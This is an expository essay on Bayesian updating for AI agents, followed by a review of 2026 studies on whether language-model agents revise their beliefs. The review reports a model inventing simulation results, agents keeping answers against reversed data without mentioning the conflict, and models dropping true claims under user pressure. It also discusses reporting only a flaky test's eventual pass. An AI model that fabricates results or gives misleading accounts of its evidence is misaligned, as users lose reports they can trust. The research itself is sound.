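
The traditional argument that an agent's credences at a single time should obey the probability axioms involves bets. If an agent has credence 0.6 that its patch works and 0.5 that it doesn't, and values bets by its credences, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the patch works and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the patch fails. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses ten cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can construct one against any credences that break the axioms, but cannot construct one from a finite set of bets at the agent's own odds if the credences obey them.

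An agent can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and give the agent a sure gain. The argument is therefore more convincing as a point about consistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the agent values them at $1.10.

David Lewis extended the argument to changes over time, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Suppose the coding agent plans to move only to 0.5 if the error appears. By its own credences, the probability of the error is $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.12$. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it three bets at prices it considers fair:

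| The bet pays if | Payment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| the error appears and the interface has changed | $300 | $24 |
| the error does not appear | $200 | $176 |
| the error appears | $50 | $6 |

The agent pays $206 in total. If there is no error, it collects $200 and loses $6. If the error appears, it collects $50 from the third bet, and the first bet now pays $300 if the interface has changed. The agent's credence in that is now 0.5, so it will sell the bet back for $150, which again brings its receipts to $200 and its loss to $6. If an agent plans to move too far, the bookmaker can reverse the bets. The bookmaker has no such strategy against an agent that plans to condition.

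Bas van Fraassen noticed that the bookmaker has to know the plan in advance. Someone who makes no plan and ends up at 0.5 after seeing the error can't be exploited this way, so the argument only shows that an agent shouldn't plan to depart from conditioning. This limitation matters less for a program than for a person, because anyone who can run the program on test inputs can learn how it responds. Gallow objects that the argument is invalid if we relax its assumptions about evidence.

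### The accuracy argument

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argued for conditioning without appealing to bets, by asking which plan an agent should expect to give it the most accurate credences.

Accuracy here is measured by the Brier score, where lower is better. According to the coding agent's prior, the interface has changed in two thirds of the cases where the error appears. Because the Brier score is proper, the agent minimizes its expected score in those cases by planning to adopt a credence of two thirds. The same reasoning gives a credence of about 14% if no error appears. Across both cases, the agent expects a score of 0.130 if it conditions, 0.134 if it moves only to 0.5 after an error, and 0.160 if it ignores the evidence.

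Greaves and Wallace proved that conditioning is the only plan with the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that makes an honest report the only best report. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives James Joyce's reason for requiring such a rule. Any credence could be the only reasonable one in some situation, such as when the agent learns that the objective chance is exactly that number. A good measure of accuracy shouldn't make some other credence look equally good to that agent.

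The proof adapts an older argument by Peter Brown about actions, and *Bayesian epistemology III* (Pettigrew, 2012) sets out the two side by side. Brown showed that an agent should expect conditioning to lead to later choices at least as good as those from any other plan for updating. In the locked-chest game, the ideal credence that the lock has changed is 57% after the key fails twice. An agent that moved only to 40% would keep using the key, which now has a 34% chance of working, instead of the hammer, which has a 57% chance.

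The main weakness of the accuracy argument is that the agent judges each plan by its own prior, so an agent with an absurd prior will also expect to do best by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a result by Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew that doesn't rely on the agent's expectations. If an agent plans anything other than conditioning, some other combination of prior and plan has a better total score in every possible state of the world. But many priors pass this test, so the result doesn't show which prior to start with.

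The argument also assumes that the agent maximises expected accuracy. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed that the argument supports a different rule for agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. For the argument to work, the agent must also be able to list in advance what it might observe, which is a problem when the true explanation is one the agent has never considered.

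### Changes of mind an agent can foresee

Conditioning implies that an agent's expected future credence equals its present one. Suppose the agent will observe exactly one of $E_1, \ldots, E_n$. Weighting each possible posterior by the probability of reaching it gives

$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,P(H \mid E_i) = \sum_i P(H \wedge E_i) = P(H).$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up all the ways $H$ can be true. The coding agent has a 12% chance of moving to two thirds and an 88% chance of moving to about 14%, which average out to its current credence of 20%.

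The agent can still know that its credence will probably fall. Here it has an 88% chance of a small fall and a 12% chance of a large rise. The rule requires only that the expected change, averaged over both outcomes, be zero. If the agent is sure that the release notes will convince it that the interface has changed, it should be convinced already. It also can't count a passing test as evidence for its patch and dismiss every failure as flakiness, because if a pass would raise its credence, a failure must lower it.

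Claude's confidence fell during the coding tasks of Kaddour and colleagues, but this may still be consistent with the rule, which is about what the agent itself expects. An agent that underestimates how hard its tasks are could condition correctly and still lose confidence on most of them. Once it knows about this pattern, it should start with lower confidence.

The rule has exceptions when an agent expects to lose evidence or to reason badly. William Talbott imagined someone who remembers eating spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. She eats spaghetti one night in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten the dinner, so her credence that she ate spaghetti that night will drop to about 10%. Foreseeing this gives her no reason to lower her credence today. David Christensen's example is a person who has taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly.

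Like the spaghetti eater, a coding agent will lose its evidence when the logs it is reading drop out of its context. Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that an agent should keep beliefs its earlier evidence supported, even if its later evidence no longer supports them, because dropping them would foreseeably make it less accurate. This would justify writing the conclusion and the agent's credence in it to an external belief store before the logs disappear.

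These exceptions are also a problem for the betting argument. Van Fraassen used similar bets to defend Reflection, the principle that an agent should defer to its own future credences, and the spaghetti example seems to show that Reflection is sometimes wrong. If the bets mislead there, they might also mislead about conditioning. Briggs proposed a test to separate good arguments of this kind from bad ones, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test's standard for coherence is too strict. The accuracy argument seems safer because it doesn't involve bets placed at different times.

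### Resilience

Two equal credences can warrant very different responses to the same evidence. For example, a coding agent might have credence 0.5 that each of two deployment scripts will run without errors next time. It has hardly any experience with the first script, but it has seen the second succeed in about half of several hundred runs.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a success rate with a Beta$(a, b)$ distribution, where $a$ and $b$ work like counts of earlier successes and failures. The credence that the next run will succeed is $a/(a+b)$, and each success adds 1 to $a$ while each failure adds 1 to $b$. If the agent's credence about the first script comes from Beta(2, 2), five successes in a row raise it to $7/9$, or 0.78. If its credence about the second comes from Beta(200, 200), the same five successes raise it to $205/405$, or 0.506. Both credences obey the expected-posterior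 rule, but the first can move much further.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Brian Skyrms later gave a precise measure of resilience, which is how little a probability would change in response to new information. He took a list of further facts an agent might learn and measured the largest change that conditioning on them would cause. Joyce connected the two ideas, arguing that the weight of the evidence is reflected mainly in how stable a credence is.

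Resilience depends on which new facts the agent might learn. Fifty more runs would barely move its credence about the second script, but a note saying that someone rewrote the script this morning should move it a lot. The Beta calculation doesn't account for this difference because it assumes that the success rate never changes. Even after fifty failures in a row, it would give the next run a 44% chance of success.

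### What would change the agent's mind?

To know what would change its mind, an agent needs to know how probable each possible observation is under its hypothesis and under the rivals. It also needs to know at what credence it would act differently. In the chest game, it takes a likelihood ratio of about 15 to make the hammer the better choice. Each failure of the key supplies a factor of 5, so the agent can work out before it touches the lock that one failure won't be enough and two will. (Deciding which observation to look for next is a further problem.)

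Karl Popper demanded that scientists say in advance which results would refute their theory. He complained in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. In Bayesian terms, neither act is much more probable under such a theory than under its rivals, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither act is much evidence for the theory. A defender who names a refuting result is committed to giving that result a low probability if the theory is true. Popper would not have fully accepted this reading, because he denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable.

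An agent has to assign likelihoods before seeing the result, because otherwise it can always decide that its hypothesis made the result likely. Even if it does, a prediction may fail because a background assumption is false.

Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that if the claim were false, the test would probably have shown it. A Bayesian would express this as a low probability of passing if the claim is false. Suppose a correct patch passes a test suite 95% of the time. If a wrong patch passes a careless suite 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6, and a pass raises the credence that the patch is correct from 50% to 61%. If a wrong patch passes a thorough suite 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and the credence rises to 95%.

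Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about how much the testing procedure matters. Suppose a wrong patch passes a flaky test 40% of the time, and an agent runs the test up to five times, stopping at the first pass. A wrong patch will then pass at least once 92% of the time. If a user hears only that the test eventually passed, both sides agree that this is almost no evidence that the patch is right. But if the user sees the result of every run, the Bayesian likelihood ratio is the same whether the agent fixed the number of runs in advance or stopped at the first pass. For Mayo the stopping rule still matters, because it affects how easily the procedure could have given a misleading result.

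Bayesians can reply that the chance of an agent misleading itself this way is limited. If one hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio in favour of a false rival has an expected value of at most 1 at every stage, so the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the agent keeps testing. This limit holds only if the agent fixes the likelihoods beforehand and counts every result, which gives a Bayesian reason for Popper's demand.

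### Certainty and uncertain evidence

If an agent gives a hypothesis a credence of 0, conditioning can never raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Nor can conditioning lower a credence of 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended using credences of 0 and 1 only for logical falsehoods and truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. A very small credence is much less of a problem than zero, because twenty independent observations that each favour a hypothesis by 2 to 1 will raise its credence from one in a million to about even odds.

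Conditioning itself conflicts with Cromwell's rule, because it gives the evidence a credence of 1. If the coding agent misreads a version number and conditions on what it thinks it saw, no later observation can correct the mistake.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his example, which Wu also discusses, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green than that it is blue or violet, without becoming certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule takes the new credences in the alternatives $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ as given, and calculates the credence in any other claim $A$ as

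$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E_i)\,P_{\text{new}}(E_i).$$

Suppose an agent thinks a library is at either version 2 or version 3, and a blurred screenshot of the version number raises its credence in version 3 from 0.2 to 0.7. The agent thinks its call will fail with probability 0.9 on version 3 and 0.1 on version 2. Its credence that the call will fail therefore rises from $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ to $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 stay the same because the screenshot only gave information about the version. If it had also shown a warning about the call, the rule would not apply in this form.

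The betting argument also supports Jeffrey's rule, again only for plans made in advance. The accuracy argument gives it less support. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew considered the credences that fit the new evidence and selected those with the best expected Brier score, calculated from the agent's prior. This method gives different results from Jeffrey's rule. In the screenshot example, it would reduce the agent's credence that the call fails on version 3 from 90% to 61%, though the agent has learned nothing about how version 3 behaves. Ben Levinstein saw this difference as a reason to reject the Brier score, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew later showed that no additive strictly proper score yields Jeffrey's rule by this method.

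Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of the evidence can also change the result. If one screenshot sets the agent's credence in version 3 to 0.7 and a second sets it to 0.6, the agent ends at 0.6, but in the opposite order it ends at 0.7. Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that the input should describe how strongly the experience favours each alternative, not the resulting credence. The first screenshot moved the odds from 1:4 to 7:3, a factor of about 9.3, and the second moved them to 3:2, a factor of about 0.64. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives 3:2 in either order.

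An agent can also keep ordinary conditioning but use a larger set of propositions. *Superconditioning* (2024) represents a change of credence as conditioning in a finer probability space, which includes a proposition for what the agent learned even if the agent couldn't have expressed it. This is easier to imagine for software than for someone looking at cloth by candlelight, because the screenshot is an exact array of pixels and the agent can be sure what input it received. It can put its uncertainty into the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of those pixels on version 2 and on version 3.

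### Evidence from other people and other agents

Reports can be treated in the same way. An agent that reads a forum post saying that the interface has changed should condition on the post having appeared, not on its claim being true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a post if the interface has changed, divided by its probability if it hasn't. If those probabilities are 90% and 30%, the ratio is 3, and a credence of 20% rises to 43%. If such a post is equally likely whether or not the interface has changed, the ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 20%. Wu notes that a model that learns about outside events solely from text has only reports as evidence of them, so the reliability of those reports affects everything it believes about those events.

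An agent often doesn't know how reliable a source is. Suppose a source is equally likely to be careful or useless. A careful source makes a claim 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, while a useless one makes it half the time either way. Averaged over the two possibilities, the agent would hear the claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Hearing the claim should also change how much the agent trusts the source. If the agent's prior credence in the claim was 1%, hearing it would raise that to only 2.3% and lower the agent's credence that the source is careful from 50% to 18%.

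The agent should also consider why it received one report and not another. If a helper agent only passes on successful tests, the agent can learn little from a report of a passed test about how many failed. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Miriam Schoenfield's general version of this point. When the possible pieces of evidence don't form a neat list of exclusive alternatives, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to condition on the fact that the agent received the evidence, which may have different implications from the evidence itself.

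Several reports may have a single origin. Five independent forum posts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 243 and would raise a credence from 20% to 98%. If the last four only copied the first, the credence should rise only to 43%. If the second author had an even chance of copying the first and otherwise judged independently, the second post has a ratio of only about 1.5. Copies of one language model may likewise share errors, because they learned from the same text.

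Averaging credences doesn't solve this problem. Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups whose members tossed coins with the same unknown bias and repeatedly averaged their credences with those of others. The groups were more accurate when members updated on their own tosses using a rule that favours the best explanation than when they updated by conditioning. Pettigrew replied that averaging is at fault and that the other rule merely compensates for it.

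Averaging two agents' credences can understate their combined evidence. When two coding agents each start with 20% credence in a hypothesis, see an error with a likelihood ratio of 8 in its favor, and move to two thirds, their average is also two thirds. That is correct if both read the same log, but if they saw independent errors, the combined likelihood ratio is 64 and their credence should be 94%. Agents that exchange only their final credences can't tell which answer is right, so they also need to exchange their evidence and where it came from.

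## Do language-model agents change their minds when the evidence says they should?

In some recent experiments, language models calculate posteriors almost exactly, while in others, agents doing scientific work get a result that counts against their hypothesis and continue as before. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how much of the work the experimenters did for the model.

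### Computing a posterior on request

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether models' stated probabilities were consistent enough to count as credences. Their Dutch-book test gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B 30 sets of related questions about future events. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they usually failed on more than half the sets. Gemini, for example, gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. When the models could see their earlier answers, Gemini failed on three of the 30 sets and Gemma on one.

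The test is strict because it counts any discrepancy, and the models' answers vary somewhat at random. Even so, much of their consistency seems to come from rereading their earlier answers. An agent that works across many sessions therefore can't rely on its weights to keep its credences consistent.

Next, Filbry and colleagues gave models evidence to condition on. In their ProteinWorld game, a model must identify which of eight fictional proteins it has been given from measurements of hidden attributes. The proteins and attributes have invented names, so the model can't answer from memory. The prompt supplied the prior, the probability distributions linking each protein to each measurement, and the results so far, so the model only had to give the posterior.

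None of the five open-weight models tested could reliably update their credences to fit the evidence without reasoning first. In a small example with four equally probable proteins, one measurement practically ruled out two of them and favoured the third over the fourth by about 29 to 1. The correct credences were therefore 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, as if the likelihood ratio had been only 1.8. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer. Over whole games, reasoning brought the newer models close to the exact posteriors, and Gemma did as well as an ideal Bayesian player.

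In a harder version, the attributes affected one another in ways that meant the likelihoods had no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation. When it couldn't run code, it described a simulation and invented the results, giving 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave zero probability to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%, contrary to Cromwell's rule. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within 1.5 percentage points of the reference values.

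The researchers also used the game of 20 Questions, in which a model narrows down the possible animals by asking yes-or-no questions. The models supplied their own likelihoods, such as the probability of "yes" to "does it swim?" if the animal is a penguin. With reasoning, Gemma's posteriors mostly matched what its own likelihoods implied for up to ten questions. The test checks only consistency, so a model that wrongly thought penguins could fly might still pass.

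### Revising beliefs during research

An agent doing research has to decide which results matter. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to discover something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or how a circuit was wired. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each run with two scaffolds (programs that format a model's prompts and run its tool calls).

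The researchers turned each agent trace into a graph. They labelled each step by what it did: stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, judging, changing a belief, or committing to a conclusion. A link joined two steps if one depended on the other or referred back to it. An agent that tests a hypothesis and revises it produces a loop, while one that simply makes one tool call after another produces a chain. The researchers then counted how many traces contained each of several patterns:

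| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent never changed a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

An agent whose first hypothesis passes every test has nothing to revise, and a procedural task may give it little to doubt, so the 26% is not the share of refutations that led to a revision. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of traces on procedural tasks and in 60% on tasks that required discovering something hidden. The 60% is more worrying, because an agent can't identify an unknown ion, for example, without using its test results.

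Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps, so the figures depend on how well it identifies changes of belief in traces, including its own. It could label only what the agents had written down. Two human experts also annotated traces, but their annotations support the findings about task performance, not these percentages.

Much stronger models have appeared since the study. But among the models it tested, the better ones stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, while connecting the two in much the same way as the weaker ones. A more capable model may therefore solve more tasks without getting much better at revising its beliefs.

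### Answers that outlast their evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models with a method that doesn't depend on interpreting traces. They took 18 benchmark questions about gene activity in individual cells and edited the data files. One edit shuffled the data without affecting the answer, another removed the evidence for the answer, and a third reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

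In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as the only option left.

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, original data | 98% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
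| Correct, no data at all | 85% | 89% | 74% | 81% | 80% |
| Reported the loss when evidence was removed | 41% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| Changed answer to fit reversed evidence | 59% | 52% | 72% | 65% | 63% |

When evidence was missing, the three Claude models (the first three in the table) said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the old answer. When the evidence pointed to a different option, they kept the old answer 30% of the time. Shuffling the data made almost no difference, so the changes of answer weren't just random variation.

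Keeping the old answer can be rational when the evidence is gone and the agent must pick an option, because its best guess may come from memory. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", Claude agents' credit for the old answer fell by more than half.

Keeping the old answer when the evidence is reversed is harder to excuse. If hundreds of papers support a gene's usual role, an agent might reasonably suspect that the samples were mislabelled, but it should then mention the conflict. Most of the runs that kept the old answer didn't mention it. The agents accepted only 67% of the reversals that would not have surprised a biologist, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. They did seem to detect a problem, since only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of the runs that switched.

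To test whether the agents were bad at the analysis, the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could do the analysis, but their existing beliefs about the genes made them less likely to follow the results. Replacing the names also removed other cues, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

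On four artificial genetics problems, where memory offered little help, the agents were limited mainly by ability. Their answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other, but even Opus 5.5 answered correctly only 42% of the time.

### A protocol that demands belief changes

Requiring agents to revise their beliefs might help if they can do so but tend not to. In Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, agents running on GPT-5.5 had to explain which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favours in a family of compounds. One agent planned its work, carried out the plan and replanned. Another used the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that records each hypothesis and its credence in an external belief store. Under this protocol, an agent can change a credence only by attaching evidence, and it can declare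 a hypothesis supported only at a credence of 0.8 or more and refuted only at 0.2 or less.

Over three runs, the planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on changing a stated belief. With the protocol, 78% of transitions from evidence led straight to a belief change. On a related task, an agent began with 50% credence in a textbook explanation of how the atoms arrange themselves, and lowered it to 14% in response to the evidence. It then tried a modified version at 58%, lowered that to 18%, and looked elsewhere for an explanation.

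The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers automatically counted a belief change whenever the protocol agent attached evidence and changed a credence. The planning agent had no tool for doing this, so they could count a change only if a language model found one in its free text, and the agent may have changed its mind without writing that down.

The protocol also doesn't ensure that the changes are the right size, because the agent chooses the new credence and judges whether its own evidence is good enough. Every hypothesis that began above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high credences only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested its high-credence hypotheses hard enough. They compared how the two agents spent their steps, so we can't tell from that comparison which agent reached better conclusions.

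Even with these limits, the result bears on Ríos-García and colleagues' claim that better scaffolds alone can't repair agents' reasoning. In their statistical model, the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in task success. But neither of their scaffolds required agents to record credences, so the 1.5% figure is weak evidence about a scaffold that does. A model must still be capable enough to use such a protocol. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of them.

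### When a tool should override the model's answer

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good answer because of weak evidence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, propose a threshold for when a tool's output should change an answer. Let $\eta$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the correct answer before using the tool, and $\nu$ the log-odds suggested by the tool's output as the model interprets it. If the model gives the tool a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, its final log-odds are

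$$\rho = \eta + \lambda(\nu - \eta).$$

Suppose the tool's output suggests odds of 4:1 for the correct answer, and the model gives it a weight of one half. A model that started at even odds improves to 2:1. A model that started at 19:1 falls to about 8.7:1, which lowers its credence in the correct answer from 95% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues proved that if $\eta$ is at least as high as the average value of $\nu$, any weight on the tool makes the model's expected logarithmic score worse. If $\eta$ is lower, a small enough weight improves the score.

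An agent that conditioned correctly on accurate likelihoods wouldn't need this rule. Evidence can occasionally mislead such an agent, but on average it raises the log-odds of the true hypothesis. The threshold protects a model that misinterprets evidence. One model, for example, was 99% confident in a multiple-choice option stating correctly that two expressions for a number were both right. It ran Python, which confirmed both, but then switched with 99% confidence to an option that gave only the number, because that option seemed more direct.

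The researchers compared answers with and without tools on four sets of reasoning questions. In their main model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, using the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one in 15.2% of cases where the initial belief was stronger than the tool's estimated support, and in 0.5% of the others. Some of this difference is inevitable, because credence in the right answer can fall further when it starts high. When the researchers randomly swapped the sizes of the changes in credence between cases of similar difficulty, credence in the right answer still fell from above one half to below it in 10.2% of the cases with strong initial beliefs, compared with 15.3% in the actual data. The excess of 5.1 percentage points is real, but much smaller than the 14.7-point gap in the first comparison.

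They also gave three fairly small models the same misleading clue, presented in different ways, on questions chosen because the clue had already hurt performance. The models abandoned a correct answer 69% of the time when the prompt called the clue a reflection, 50% when it called it a tool result, and 44% when it presented it as ordinary context. The rate fell to 19% when the prompt called the clue a tool result but told the model to limit its authority. A tool result may deserve more trust than a note of unknown origin, but calling the same words a reflection gives no new reason to believe them.

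An agent can't apply the threshold directly, because it would need to know the correct answer to calculate $\eta$. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared how firmly the model settled on its answer with and without the tool. When the two answers disagreed, this comparison was 10 to 13 percentage points more accurate than a vote weighted by the model's confidence, but it chose correctly only 34 to 39% of the time.

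### Evidence and pressure

A user's objection can be evidence. Suppose a user objects to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the answer being wrong. A model that was 95% sure should drop to 86% and keep its answer, while one that was 60% sure should drop to 33% and reconsider. Repeating the objection more forcefully adds little evidence. If the user would object whatever the answer was, the objection should not change the model's confidence at all.

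Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Sokol and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found it widespread in models trained on human ratings. This is probably because the raters preferred answers that agreed with them.

Sokol and colleagues tested whether models would abandon well-established claims when a user pressured them without offering any evidence. The claims were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Over as many as 20 turns, the user appealed to friendship, questioned whether a language model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it.

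All eight models from October 2025 eventually gave in to the user, usually within three to eight turns. Some agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. Eight successor models from February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship better, but the researchers still got all of them to give in. They typically conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data, then said they couldn't be sure of the particular fact, and finally withdrew the claim. None admitted that it couldn't answer the user's argument but kept the claim anyway.

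That would have been reasonable. The argument that a model only knows statistical patterns applies equally to "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is flat", so it is no reason to prefer the second. At most, it is a reason to be less certain in general. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it either accepted the false claim or suspended judgment, though suspending judgment is much easier to defend. A single failure in five runs was enough to count, so the results show that models can give way but don't measure how often. Some models may also have been playing along with the user, although the researchers excluded answers that were openly hypothetical.

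Beliefs can also shift gradually over many conversations. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) distinguish revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, which happens without any. They tested how well seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tracked users' changing beliefs in 2,400 written or generated conversation histories, each spanning 10 to 50 sessions. Models that adapted most to the user were prone to drift, while models that kept closer to the facts missed real changes of mind.

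Because the test concerns the user's beliefs, it is only weak evidence about how agents revise their own. Still, training a model to resist pressure could similarly make it slower to accept a correction. A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on a test that only counts abandoned answers, so the test should also include correct objections.

### Ability or habit?

One explanation for these results is that recent models can calculate what the evidence supports but don't habitually do so in open-ended work. The ProteinWorld prompt supplied the hypotheses, prior and likelihoods, identified the relevant results, and included an instruction to calculate the posterior. An agent trying to identify an unknown ion has to set up and carry out this kind of calculation unprompted, then let the result affect its next step. A mistake at any stage can leave its belief unchanged, and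 some of these mistakes have causes other than habit.

The best evidence that habits matter is that GPT-5.5 recorded no belief changes while planning but many when asked for them as part of the protocol. The experiment with hidden gene names shows that agents can analyse evidence they would otherwise ignore, but it doesn't show that they ignored it out of habit. They may have considered the data but given too much weight to their prior knowledge.

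Other results suggest that the agents also lacked ability. Ríos-García and colleagues inserted steps from earlier successful runs into an agent's history. On procedural tasks such as machine learning, one or two of these steps improved performance. In spectroscopy, ion identification and chemical synthesis planning, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. If they had only needed a reminder to reason carefully, a good start should have helped more. Separate quizzes showed that two of the three models lacked most of the knowledge needed for spectroscopy and synthesis planning.

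GPT-4o also has no built-in reasoning mode, and Filbry and colleagues found that models without reasoning are bad at conditioning on evidence even when they have all the numbers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the traces of all three models had a similar structure.

Agents may also be bad at estimating likelihoods. ProteinWorld supplied them, and 20 Questions accepted whatever the model believed, so neither shows whether a model can judge, for example, how probable a faint spectral line would be under each of two rival molecular structures. An agent with poor likelihood estimates could reach the wrong conclusion even if it updated after every result and did the arithmetic correctly.

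An experiment could separate these explanations by turning ProteinWorld into an open-ended task, in which the agent would identify a protein and write a report without being asked for its credences. The experimenters would know the exact posterior at every step, so they could tell when the agent's actions no longer made sense. They could then give the agent's log to a fresh copy of the same model and ask it for the posterior. If the copy gave the correct posterior where the agent had acted against it, the problem would be habit.

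In a second version, the experimenters would replace the probability distributions with past measurements. If the copy also failed in this version, that would suggest it has trouble estimating likelihoods. In a third version, they would give the proteins familiar names but unfamiliar properties to test how much prior knowledge interferes. Each version should include results that support the agent's current belief, because an agent told to reconsider after every result may learn to revise when it shouldn't.

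The outcome would affect how engineers should fix the problem. Requiring an agent to state its credences after each result should remove most of the errors if habit is the main cause, but if the likelihoods are wrong, it would only record the bad credences without correcting them.

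## What evidence should an agent look for next?

An agent can weigh every result correctly and still learn little if it runs the wrong tests. The coding agent whose call failed could run the call again, print the library's version number, read the release notes or ask the user. Each takes time, and the agent has to judge what it would learn from each one before trying it.

### Expected information gain

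The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), proposed rating an experiment by how much uncertainty it should remove. He measured uncertainty by Claude Shannon's entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the agent's credences in the rival hypotheses. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally probable hypotheses and 0 when the agent is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment $\xi$ is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the result $y$:

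$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \sum_y p(y \mid \xi)\, H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)],$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the hypotheses.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Either result leaves the agent with credences of 90% and 10%, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. If the test's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the agent would end with credences of 60% and 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the gain would be only 0.03 bits.

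The gain also equals the entropy of the result minus the average entropy the result would still have if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, so an unpredictable test isn't necessarily informative. If a flaky test passes half the time whether or not the patch is right, its result has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing whether the patch is right wouldn't make the result easier to predict, so the gain is zero.

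Filbry and colleagues point out that an agent calculates these gains from its current credences, so a mistaken credence also leads to a poor choice of experiment. An agent that gives almost no credence to the true explanation will expect almost no gain from a test that could reveal it.

### Evidence that could change a decision

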